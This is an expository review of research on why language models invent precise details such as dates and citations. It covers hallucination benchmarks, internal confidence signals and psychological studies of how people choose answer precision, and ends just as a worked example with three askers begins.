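The columns overlap because the judge fails the content whenever it fails the reference. Without search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real paper for something the paper didn't support. Search removed most of the false references but left that share almost unchanged. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut the share from at least 45% to about 23%. One possible reason for the difference is that Claude cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open.

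*HalluHard* suggests that models do better on references than on detailed findings because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its findings may appear only in the full text. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of facts that are rare in training data. In the programming results, models similarly invented more function calls than software packages.

But this doesn't compare the same fact at two levels of detail, because a paper's findings are not a more precise version of its title. The judge also fails claims that the source only partly supports, and it can fail a true claim that cites the wrong source. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content. The content figures are therefore less certain, although the disagreement is too small to explain the whole gap.

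A model can give more detail while making fewer errors per claim. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning switched off and 920 at the highest reasoning setting, but its rate of unsupported claims fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. The extra reasoning may have improved its accuracy enough to outweigh any added risk from the detail.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing outline and detail for the same subject. Its program picks a random entry from Wikidata, such as a person, a business or a painting, and prompts a model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The program compares the answer with a description of the subject to check that the model is writing about the right thing and, if it is, checks the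 three facts.

Five small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, failed the first check in an average of 55% of the answers they attempted. When they passed it, they got about 52% of the facts wrong. GPT-5 failed the first check 8% of the time but got 24% of the facts wrong. So GPT-5 was much better than the small models at recognising subjects, but its advantage on details was smaller.

About 40% of the stronger models' answers contained one wrong fact, and 19% contained two or three. The figures would be 43% and 18% if errors were independent and each fact had a 27% chance of being wrong, which is roughly the average for the larger commercial models. This suggests that when a user asks for several details at once, the chance of error grows much as it would if errors were independent.

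These errors include omissions as well as fabrications, because the program also marks a fact as wrong if the answer leaves it out. The first check is also fairly rough. It relies on how similar the answer is to the description, and it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the check on individual facts.

Alansari and Luqman (2026) report a similar pattern in *HalluScore*, which tested 17 models on 1,153 questions in Arabic. They noticed more hallucinations on questions about names and numbers, and on questions that required exact recall instead of general knowledge, but they give no figures for this. When a model's main answer was correct but it added something false, the false part was usually a name or a number.

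In their final set of 827 questions, plain knowledge questions had the lowest hallucination rates, even though many of them ask for exact facts, such as when someone discovered the parasite that causes schistosomiasis. Models did worse on questions with confusing wording or false premises. One question asks in which year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, but the two never performed together. A question that asks for an exact date can cause errors because it assumes that the event took place, as well as because it requires precision.

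These rates can't be applied to ordinary questions, because Alansari and Luqman kept only the questions from the trial on which at least three models had hallucinated, then wrote 500 more to target the weaknesses they had found.

### When models abstain

*HalluHard* also includes 350 short questions, many of which ask for one or two exact details. One asks for the dimensions of a little-known artwork, and another for the DOI (permanent identifier) of a paper with six citations. Models abstained much more often on the short questions than in the long, open-ended conversations.

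A likely reason is that a model without the requested detail may have nothing else to say. In a long answer, it can always move on to another claim, so it may never reach a point where "I don't know" is the natural response. However, the two sets covered different subjects, and the long answers had to include citations, which may have led models to invent some. The comparison therefore can't show that the question's breadth made the difference.

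Models also differ greatly in how often they abstain. When Robertson and colleagues gave models the same kind of request, GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 56%.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the right subject in 38.8% of their responses, which suggests that they knew about a similar number of subjects. But Llama declined 31% of the requests and described the wrong thing in 30%, while Gemma declined only 3% and described the wrong thing in 59%. A fabrication rate for one type of question may therefore reflect the model's willingness to abstain as much as the question.

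Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on abstention either. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, Kirichenko and colleagues reported that reasoning made models abstain less. On the short questions in *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

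### Obscure subjects and plausible guesses

Some of the short questions in *HalluHard* use the same templates to ask about real but obscure artworks and papers and about works that don't exist. This separates the effect of the subject from the effect of the wording. Models gave false answers more often about the real works and abstained more often on the invented ones.

*HalluHard*'s explanation is that an obscure work has left traces in the training data, which may make the work seem familiar without supplying the answer. A guess then has some chance of being right. If so, a model may be more likely to invent a birthday for Halloran, whose year of birth it probably knows, than for someone it has never encountered. The test didn't measure what the models knew, so this remains a hypothesis. But the difference between real and invented works can't come from how specific the questions were,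 because they asked for the same kinds of detail about both.

The kind of fact matters as well. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, examine how models represent relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. Inside a model, a list of numbers (a vector) represents each subject and each answer. For each relation, the researchers look for one simple transformation that turns the vector for any subject, s, into the vector for its correct answer, o. If ô is the result of the transformation, they calculate

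Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)],

using subjects that they left out when fitting the transformation. Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means that much the same transformation works for every subject, and Lu and colleagues call such a relation more linear.

They then asked four small models 3,000 questions about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. They counted any answer other than a refusal as a hallucination, since the subjects didn't exist. The models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The link also appeared in a model with 123 billion parameters.

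This result doesn't fit a simple rule that more precise questions cause more fabrication. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, while that between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62. If the pattern holds, models will name a country for the nonexistent Tedoso Hall more readily than a chief executive for the nonexistent Dalete Systems, although a country is a much less specific answer than a person's name. A model can pick a likely country without knowing anything about the building, as one did when it placed Tedoso Hall in the United States.

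With real subjects, the models' answers were more accurate for the more linear relations. The same linear structure may help a model both recall facts it knows and produce plausible guesses about facts it doesn't. Lu and colleagues note that their result is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. Some relations also have a few very common answers, which makes guessing easier, and their checks couldn't fully rule out this explanation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about back-off. A less precise answer is safer when the model has partial knowledge, but a model that knows nothing about the subject may make up even the country.

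### Questions that leave something out

Other studies seem to show that specific questions are safer. *What Makes a Good Query?* analysed 369,837 questions from 13 existing test sets. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers called the question "risky" if at least four answers were wrong. GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 features of its wording.

Questions that lacked specificity had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category. Even after the researchers adjusted for other features and the test set, these questions were about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

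The label "lack of specificity" applies if a question leaves out a necessary time, place or name, if it has several plausible meanings, or if the task is unclear, as in "Tell me about Tesla." It therefore combines underspecified questions with some broad ones. None of the 17 features records how precise the answer has to be, so "In what decade was Ines Halloran born?" and "On what day was Ines Halloran born?" could receive the same labels.

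Questions that specified a time, place or other condition were about as risky as those that didn't, after the same adjustments. Questions with irrelevant details were somewhat riskier (odds ratio 1.28). Risk seems to depend on whether a question leaves out information the model needs to answer it.

Some apparent hallucinations may be correct answers to a different reading of the question. If two botanists are called Halloran and the model gives the birthday of the wrong one, the date is correct for her but doesn't match the answer key. The study is observational and covers only GPT-4o. The type of test also made a large difference. Only 8% of questions were risky when the model was given a passage containing the answer, compared with 44.5% when it had to answer in its own words without one.

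*Wrong with Confidence* tested the effect of missing information more directly by giving five open models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so the two versions of each question could be compared.

| Outcome | Complete question | Subject missing |
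|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When information was missing, the error rate among the questions that the models answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, so they gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall. Someone who looked only at the error rate would conclude that missing information made fabrication more common.

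When the models guessed, they rarely made this clear. They stated which subject they had assumed or pointed out that information was missing in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models also gave wrong answers to 67.2% of the underspecified niche questions they attempted, compared with 28.9% of the clear general ones. That gap is well above the 15 points the researchers hypothesized. But most of the niche questions came from a medical test or from TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions, so "niche" partly means difficult or misleading. The comparison of the same question with and without its subject avoids that problem.

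Two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers relabelled 247 replies before the final analysis. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see. Even without these questions, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

### Narrowing the task

Models also seem to make fewer errors on more specific questions in *HalluHard*'s programming conversations. Error rates fell with each turn in these conversations, whereas they rose in the other three fields. The programming conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then moved to a smaller task, such as fixing one function. *HalluHard* suggests that narrower problems leave less room for plausible but wrong code.

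The way it counts errors may explain part of this. For programming, it marks a whole response as a hallucination if any package, function or setting in it is invented. In the other fields, it counts individual claims. A long program has more chances to contain an invention than a short repair, even if the model is equally reliable on each function call. A narrower task can therefore reduce the number of faulty responses just by making them shorter.

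The rise in the other fields also seems to have little to do with how precise the questions were. Models sometimes repeated their own mistakes. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model.

### Details in the question and details in the answer

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears if detail that identifies the subject is kept separate from detail that the answer must contain. Suppose again that two botanists share the surname Halloran:

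| | Several grains are acceptable | The answer must give the day |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which Halloran | When was Halloran born? | On what day was Halloran born? |
| Clear which Halloran | When was Ines Halloran born? | On what day was Ines Halloran born? |

Adding Halloran's first name gives the model information it needs. *Wrong with Confidence* shows that such information makes answers more accurate, and the correlations in *What Makes a Good Query?* suggest the same. Asking for the day tells the model nothing new about her and makes the question harder to answer correctly. A user can therefore reduce the risk of error by being specific about the subject and accepting a less precise answer.

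It is less clear whether asking for the day also makes a model more likely to invent a date when it should abstain or give only the year. None of these studies isolates that effect, and in several the more specific facts are also rarer. In *HalluHard*, a paper's findings are more detailed than its title, but they also appear in fewer places. In *KGHaluBench*, sources probably repeat a subject's basic description more often than the three facts that the program checks. Alansari and Luqman's observation about exact recall has the same problem, because they collected questions about little-known facts. In each case, rarity could explain much of the difference. *Wrong with Confidence* avoids this problem when it compares two versions of a question, but it varies the missing information rather than the required precision.

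Yona and colleagues come closer with GRANOLA-EQ, but they varied how they marked the answers, not how precise an answer the question asked for.

A better test would use the same people and facts throughout. Researchers would ask some copies of a model for a person's exact date of birth, others for the year, others when the person was born, and others for a short biography. They would record every date and abstention, and check whether each date is correct at each level of precision, such as the day or the year. This would show whether a model that answers "1931" to "When was she born?" invents a day when the user asks for one, and whether it includes a false date in a biography when nobody has asked for a date.

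Two questions in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) come close to part of this design. The paper studied how well chatbots help journalists search a collection of documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban. The most specific asked for the main arguments in one court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers.

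Hagar and colleagues put five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the user's documents. The tools had 10, 100 or 300 documents, depending on the test. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination, but they don't give separate rates for the five questions. They report that ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on the second most specific question with every number of documents tested. That question asked them to compare a court ruling with a newspaper article. The finding rests on only five responses.

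The counts for the two tools also appear to be swapped. The text reports hallucinations in 6 of 15 ChatGPT responses and 4 of 10 Gemini responses, but the study design has 10 responses from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini. The rate is 40% for both tools either way.

Invented names and numbers were a minority of the errors. More often, the tools made unsupported claims about a document's purpose or intended readers, or presented someone's opinion as fact. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about whether asking for exact details leads models to make them up.

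## Whether models know how precisely they know something

All three views require a model that can tell whether it knows the day of Halloran's birth, only the year, or neither. A model that can't tell has no basis for abstaining, giving a less specific answer that it does know, or attaching a percentage to a date.

A model can recognise her name without knowing her birthday. It may have processed hundreds of pages about her expeditions and the plants she named, none of which give the date. Some of the strongest evidence that models "know what they know" concerns only familiarity with a subject, not knowledge of particular facts about it.

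### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism that affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a factual question or declines. They traced the effects of features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

When a user asks Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar names suppress it and allow the model to answer. Haiku therefore declined to name the sport of Michael Batkin, whose name it didn't recognise, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

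The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

A model may guess when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too. His name had apparently switched off the model's tendency to decline.

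Similarly, if Halloran's name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, a model asked which day she was born may invent a date. This would also help explain why models in *HalluHard* gave false answers more often about obscure real works than about invented ones.

This account covers only part of what happens inside the model. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features far more than they normally vary to get a clear effect. They also couldn't tell whether the mechanism reflects real awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on the name. But earlier evidence from Google's Gemma models supports the basic idea. In 2024, researchers found features for known and unknown names in those models, and changing these features affected whether a model declined or invented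 an answer.

### Familiar names and correct facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models. The models had to say in one sentence who or what a given name referred to. The names were for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category.

Brzezinka recorded the activity inside each model before it began to answer. One measure was how concentrated the activity was. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally.

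The usual score for such a signal is the AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair, such as one famous name and one invented name. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Measures of concentration separated famous names from invented ones with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category. They separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the models weren't simply reacting to invented names that looked odd.

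To measure accuracy separately, Brzezinka sampled five answers for each famous athlete's name and had another language model grade them under a strict standard and a more lenient one.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | All five answers correct, strict | All five answers correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
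| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activity separated famous names from invented ones almost as well as the largest model's did, but the smallest model rarely described the athletes correctly. Small models often identified an athlete and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

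Among the famous athletes, internal signals were much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The best result was 0.93, from a classifier trained on the largest model's activity, but only nine athletes there had a wrong answer. Other combinations of model and marking standard gave inconsistent results, some no better than chance. The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. Of 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged.

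### Whether the signal depends on the fact requested

A model needs more information about its answer than whether the name is familiar. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) looked for a second signal that would show whether the model was about to give a specific or a generic answer. They used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could check that their invented names hardly ever appeared in it.

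For models with more than two billion parameters, simple classifiers separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Classifiers could also predict from the model's activity just before the answer whether it would be specific. But the models mostly gave specific answers even for invented people. The larger ones assigned higher probability to a wrong specific answer than to a correct generic one, and did so more strongly when the description of the person was longer.

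That result is weaker evidence against back-off than it seems. The generic answers included phrases such as "his hometown" and "his birthplace". People seldom write that someone "was born in his birthplace", so a model may give the phrase a low probability because it is uninformative. The test also counted all named places as specific, so it didn't distinguish a model that was about to name a city from one about to name a country. The Pythia models also weren't trained as assistants, so little in their training favored cautious answers.

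Lu and colleagues found that which attribute a question asks about affects whether models decline to answer. But their questions were about invented subjects, so the result doesn't show that models can tell which attributes they know.

With real subjects, too, an answer of the right kind doesn't show that the model has partial knowledge of the fact. Lu and colleagues found that wrong answers were more often real things of the right kind for the more linear relations. One model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. For less linear relations, models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

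### When repeated answers agree on something false

Agreement between repeated answers has an advantage over familiarity because it depends on the answer itself. Brzezinka grouped each set of five answers by meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. For the three larger models, this measure separated correct answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.78 to 0.87. But the test included obscure and invented athletes, about whom models are nearly always wrong, so it doesn't show how well agreement works when the name is familiar.

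Checking whether a model's answers agree can miss errors about familiar names. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for many years, so a lot of text mentions him and Chicago together. A model that has learned this link more strongly than his birthplace may answer "Chicago" every time. All 20 of its answers would then agree on the city, the state and the country, although only the country would be right, so their agreement would not show that the model should give a less specific answer.

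In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the same example and show that such errors are hard to detect from inside a model. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the name and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as based on an association with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

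There were 1,406 of these associated errors and 7,381 others. Detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating the other errors from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for the associated errors. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.49, no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that it can recall a false association in much the same way as a fact. They found that methods based on agreement also detected these errors poorly.

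This way of sorting errors may exaggerate the contrast. Blocking the name probably changes a confident prediction more than a vague one, so the group of associated errors may contain mostly confident answers because of how it is defined. Still, associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects but only about 1% on the least popular. A signal that works well for obscure subjects could therefore fail more often for well-known ones.

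### Confident errors about things the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts, then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

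Simhi and colleagues measured a model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of its answer, the gap in probability between its two most likely tokens, and the agreement among repeated answers. Depending on the model, the question set and the measure, 9% to 43% of errors on questions the models knew came with high certainty. These high-certainty errors affected at most about 5% of the questions the models knew, but a confidence threshold would miss them. They also tended to recur when the wording changed, which suggests they weren't just noise.

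Training a model as an assistant may make its certainty less informative. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the original version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

The six attempts are also weak evidence about partial knowledge, because the marking required the exact answer. On one set of questions, the models got about two thirds right every time and nearly a third wrong every time, with less than 4% in between. This split doesn't establish that their knowledge was all or nothing. A model that knew Halloran's year of birth but invented a different day each time would score zero out of six, the same as a model that had never encountered her.

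### Whether models act on their confidence

An accurate confidence signal is useful only if it changes what the model does. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after attempting a problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason longer when they were less confident.

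Cao and colleagues then wrote a separate program that used the ratings to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should keep its answer or try again. This raised the model's accuracy on 1,859 difficult problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them reached only 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. The ratings were much less useful for choosing between several attempts at the same problem, because they often differed little from one attempt to another. The problems involved science, programming and interpreting images, so the result may not apply to recalling facts.

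Other evidence shows that models can act on their confidence when they have a clear choice between answering and abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty was. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which under Chow's rule corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 for a wrong answer.

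But the change was gradual. If the curve has the usual logistic shape, the reported slope implies that GPT-4o would abstain about 96% of the time when it was 15% confident, as for Halloran's day of birth, and about 34% of the time when it was 90% confident, as for the year. It would usually make the right choice about each, but it would still often withhold the year.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, also found that recent leading models can base decisions on confidence in their own knowledge. How well they did so depended on whether the question tested facts or reasoning, and whether it was multiple choice. The failure to act on confidence isn't universal, but it is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary conversation, where users don't explicitly offer the model the option to abstain.

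### Confidence at each level of precision

The most direct evidence comes from Ellinger and Groh, who estimated a model's confidence separately at each level of precision for dates and places. They combined agreement among repeated answers with a test of whether the model recognised the right answer at that level. A recognition test can reveal knowledge that a model fails to produce unprompted, but it can also overstate what the model knows, since a model choosing among four dates at random would be right a quarter of the time.

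Twenty answers are enough to show that the model is more confident of Halloran's year than of the exact day. If the model answers 14 March 15% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 15% from 25%, but precise enough to distinguish it from the year's probability of 90%.

However, coarser answers always agree at least as often as finer ones, even if the model knows nothing. Suppose it guesses from Halloran's profession and first name that she was born in the 1930s, and picks dates from that decade at random. All 20 answers would agree on the decade, even if she was born in 1928. Agreement at a given level of precision is useful only if tests show that it predicts accuracy at that level.

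There is some evidence that models know how precisely they know dates and places. Jiang and colleagues found that claims covering more of a model's repeated answers were more often true. After Ellinger and Groh used their two signals in training, all four models gave coarser answers more often when the model's original confidence was low, including on kinds of questions outside the training data.

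Models do worse when they have to state how precisely they know something. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for numerical estimates with ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. Widening the ranges with conformal prediction, which bases the correction on known answers, raised this to 99%.

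Using repeated answers to estimate how precisely a model knows a date or place is therefore reasonably well supported, provided that someone checks the estimates against known answers and allows for shared false associations. The evidence for reading this precision directly from a model's internal activity is much weaker. The experiments with internal signals compared familiar names with unfamiliar ones, correct answers with wrong ones, or specific wording with generic wording. None compared a birth date that the model knew to the day with one that it knew only to the year, so it is still an assumption that internal activity shows how precisely a model knows a date.

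## Whether a less precise answer still serves the person asking

A model that can tell how precisely it knows something still has to decide whether a less precise answer is worth giving. "In 1931" may be enough for one user but no help to another who needs the exact date. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people who give uncertain answers and people who receive them.

### Why people like precise answers, even wrong ones

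Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had people rank estimates by preference. One question, described in Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One estimate was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. Participants learned that the true number was 159, so only the wide estimate was correct, yet 90% preferred the narrow one.

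This may seem to justify inventing a date, but the narrow estimate was only slightly wrong. In Yaniv and Foster's account, how bad an error seems depends on how much precision the speaker claimed:

normalized error = (true value − midpoint of the estimate) / width of the estimate.

The error of a range can be measured by dividing the distance between its midpoint and the true value by the range's width. If the true value is 159, the error is (159 − 145)/10, or 1.4, for 140 to 150, and 14 for 130 to 132. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) give an example of two people who arrive at a meeting at 5:15. One had promised to come at 5:00 and the other at "fivish", and the one who said 5:00 seems later.

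An invented birthday does very badly on this measure. If Halloran was born on 2 September 1931, "14 March 1931" is off by 172 days but given to the day, so its normalized error is 172. "In 1930" would also be wrong, but it is off by one year and given to the year, so its normalized error is only 1. A near miss is also less useful for birthdays than for quantities. An estimate of 150 countries is close enough for many purposes, but an engraver can't use a date that is six months off.

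People also tend to give estimates that are too narrow. In the 1997 paper, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. Only 43% of the ranges contained the right answer, and the typical participant's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges people gave were not significantly wider than those of another group, who could choose whatever precision they felt comfortable with.

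Overconfidence may explain part of this, but Yaniv and Foster also point to the timing of rewards. A listener notices immediately when an answer is vague, but usually finds out only later, if at all, when an answer is wrong. The same is true of a chatbot user who reads an invented birthday.

### How people choose how precise to be

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) studies how people choose between a precise answer and a less precise one. In its first experiment, 40 students answered 40 questions twice, once with a narrow answer and once with a wide one. For example, they gave both a 3-year and a 10-year range for when Boris Becker last won the men's tennis final at Wimbledon. They then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

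They chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. As a result, 59% of their answers were right, compared with 32% if they had always given the narrow answer and 75% if they had always given the wide one. They mostly chose the wide answer when the narrow one was wrong.

Two further experiments measured the students' confidence. The students chose mainly by how sure they were of the narrow answer, giving it if their confidence passed a threshold and giving the wide answer otherwise. In the third experiment, a correct wide answer earned one shekel and any error cost one shekel. When the reward for a correct narrow answer rose from two shekels to five, the estimated threshold fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the share of narrow answers rose from 19% to 29%.

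These students backed off to less precise answers much as proponents of such answers want models to do, but they weren't especially good at it. In the second experiment, the narrow answers they were 100% confident in were right only 69% of the time. A person or model that is overconfident about exact details will back off too rarely.

A confidence threshold also can't explain why anyone says "I don't know". Someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out could pass the threshold by answering "sometime between 1880 and 1970". When Goldsmith and colleagues had five people think aloud while answering, some preferred to say they didn't know, even though they could easily have given a vague answer that was almost certainly true.

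### When no answer is good enough

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, tested what people do when every answer they could give is either too doubtful or too vague. They gave 24 students 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones. They let the students answer with an exact number or a range of any width, and told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given the limits of their knowledge.

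The students were less sure of their answers to the very hard questions than to the moderately hard ones, with confidence averaging 60% and 71%. If only confidence mattered, they would have widened their ranges on the very hard questions until they were equally sure of both. They got 37% of the very hard questions right and 63% of the moderately hard ones. By one estimate of each student's confidence threshold, 45% of answers to the very hard questions fell below it, compared with 27% for the others.

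Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because the students rated these answers as less likely to be right. They also weren't relying on the ratings to warn the friend, since a second group that gave no ratings chose similar levels of precision. In another experiment, students first read short texts containing the answers to half of a set of very hard questions. They then fell below their thresholds on 25% of those questions and 45% of the rest, which suggests that the difference came from what they knew.

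Ackerman and Goldsmith then gave a new group the option of answering "don't know". The students used it for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others, and the share of answers below the threshold fell by about half, to 17%. But on the very hard questions, the answers they gave were hardly more accurate than before, at 39%. Judging by these averages, the option would reduce the number of wrong answers to 100 very hard questions from about 63 to 34, but it would also reduce the number of right answers from about 37 to 21.

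### A rule with two minimums

Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people use two criteria:

- **A confidence minimum:** the answer must be likely enough to be true.
- **An informativeness minimum:** the answer must be precise enough to be reasonable in the situation.

People give the most precise answer that they are confident enough in and that is informative enough to be useful. If no answer meets both conditions, they prefer to say "I don't know". When they can't say that, they often give an answer they aren't confident enough in.

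For a series of dates such as Halloran's, the model should give the most precise date that meets the confidence minimum, provided that date is still precise enough to be useful. If no date meets both conditions, the model should abstain.

Ackerman and Goldsmith were describing people, but their rule also works as advice for a model. The confidence minimum plays the same role as the threshold in Chow's rule, and the informativeness minimum limits how vague an answer can get. Their rule also allows a model to give an exact guess with a warning, which lowers the confidence minimum if it makes an error less harmful.

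The informativeness minimum is harder to set, because it depends on the subject and the listener. Before their experiments, Ackerman and Goldsmith had three Israeli students judge which answers were unacceptably vague. The students accepted a 30-year range for when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected US president. They found the same range too vague for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated to what is now Israel, a date every Israeli high school student learns. No fixed rule, such as "the decade is always enough", could account for both judgments.

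### How the question changes what counts as an answer

Philosophers describe a similar trade-off. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) treat a guess as an answer to a particular question. The more of the possible answers it rules out, the more informative it is. A blog post that Mandelkern co-wrote gives the example of guessing who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump" is more informative, while "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right, and the choice depends on how much weight the guesser gives to being informative and to being right.

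The same reply can therefore be a good answer to one question and useless for another:

| Question | What "the 1930s" contributes |
|---|---|
| In what decade was Halloran born? | A complete answer |
| When was Halloran born? | A rough answer, which may be enough |
| On what day was Halloran born? | It leaves 3,652 possible days |
| On what day in 1931 was Halloran born? | Nothing, since the question already implies it |

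A very specific question raises the minimum an answer must tell the person to be useful, without changing what the model knows. But it is unclear how far that minimum rises, because people often ask for more precision than they need. Someone who asks for Halloran's exact date of birth may only want to work out roughly how old she was when she published her first book. Her birth year would be enough for that, although it wouldn't answer the question as worded.

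The minimum for evidence corresponds to Grice's maxim of quality, and the minimum for information corresponds to his maxim of quantity. The speaker who answers "somewhere in the South of France" puts quality first, while Ackerman and Goldsmith's students often put quantity first when they couldn't answer "don't know".

Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should also give no more information than the situation requires. When Goldsmith and colleagues asked people how old John F. Kennedy was when he died, nobody considered giving his age in months or days. A model able to give Halloran's exact birthday correctly can likewise leave it out when someone asks which generation of botanists she belonged to.

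A vague answer is an evasion if it is too imprecise to help and the speaker presents it as a proper answer. An answer that requires no knowledge of the subject, such as "Earth" for a birthplace, is a clear case, and Yona and colleagues count such answers as trivial. "In 1931, but I don't know the day" isn't an evasion, even if the user needs the day, because the speaker says what is missing.

### Three people who ask for Halloran's birthday

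Suppose a quiz player, a biographer and a clerk each ask, "On what day was Ines Halloran born?" For all three, the model's confidence is 0.15 for 14 March 1931, 0.30 for the month, 0.90 for the year and 0.98 for the decade. The minimums in the table are invented but reflect what each person might need.

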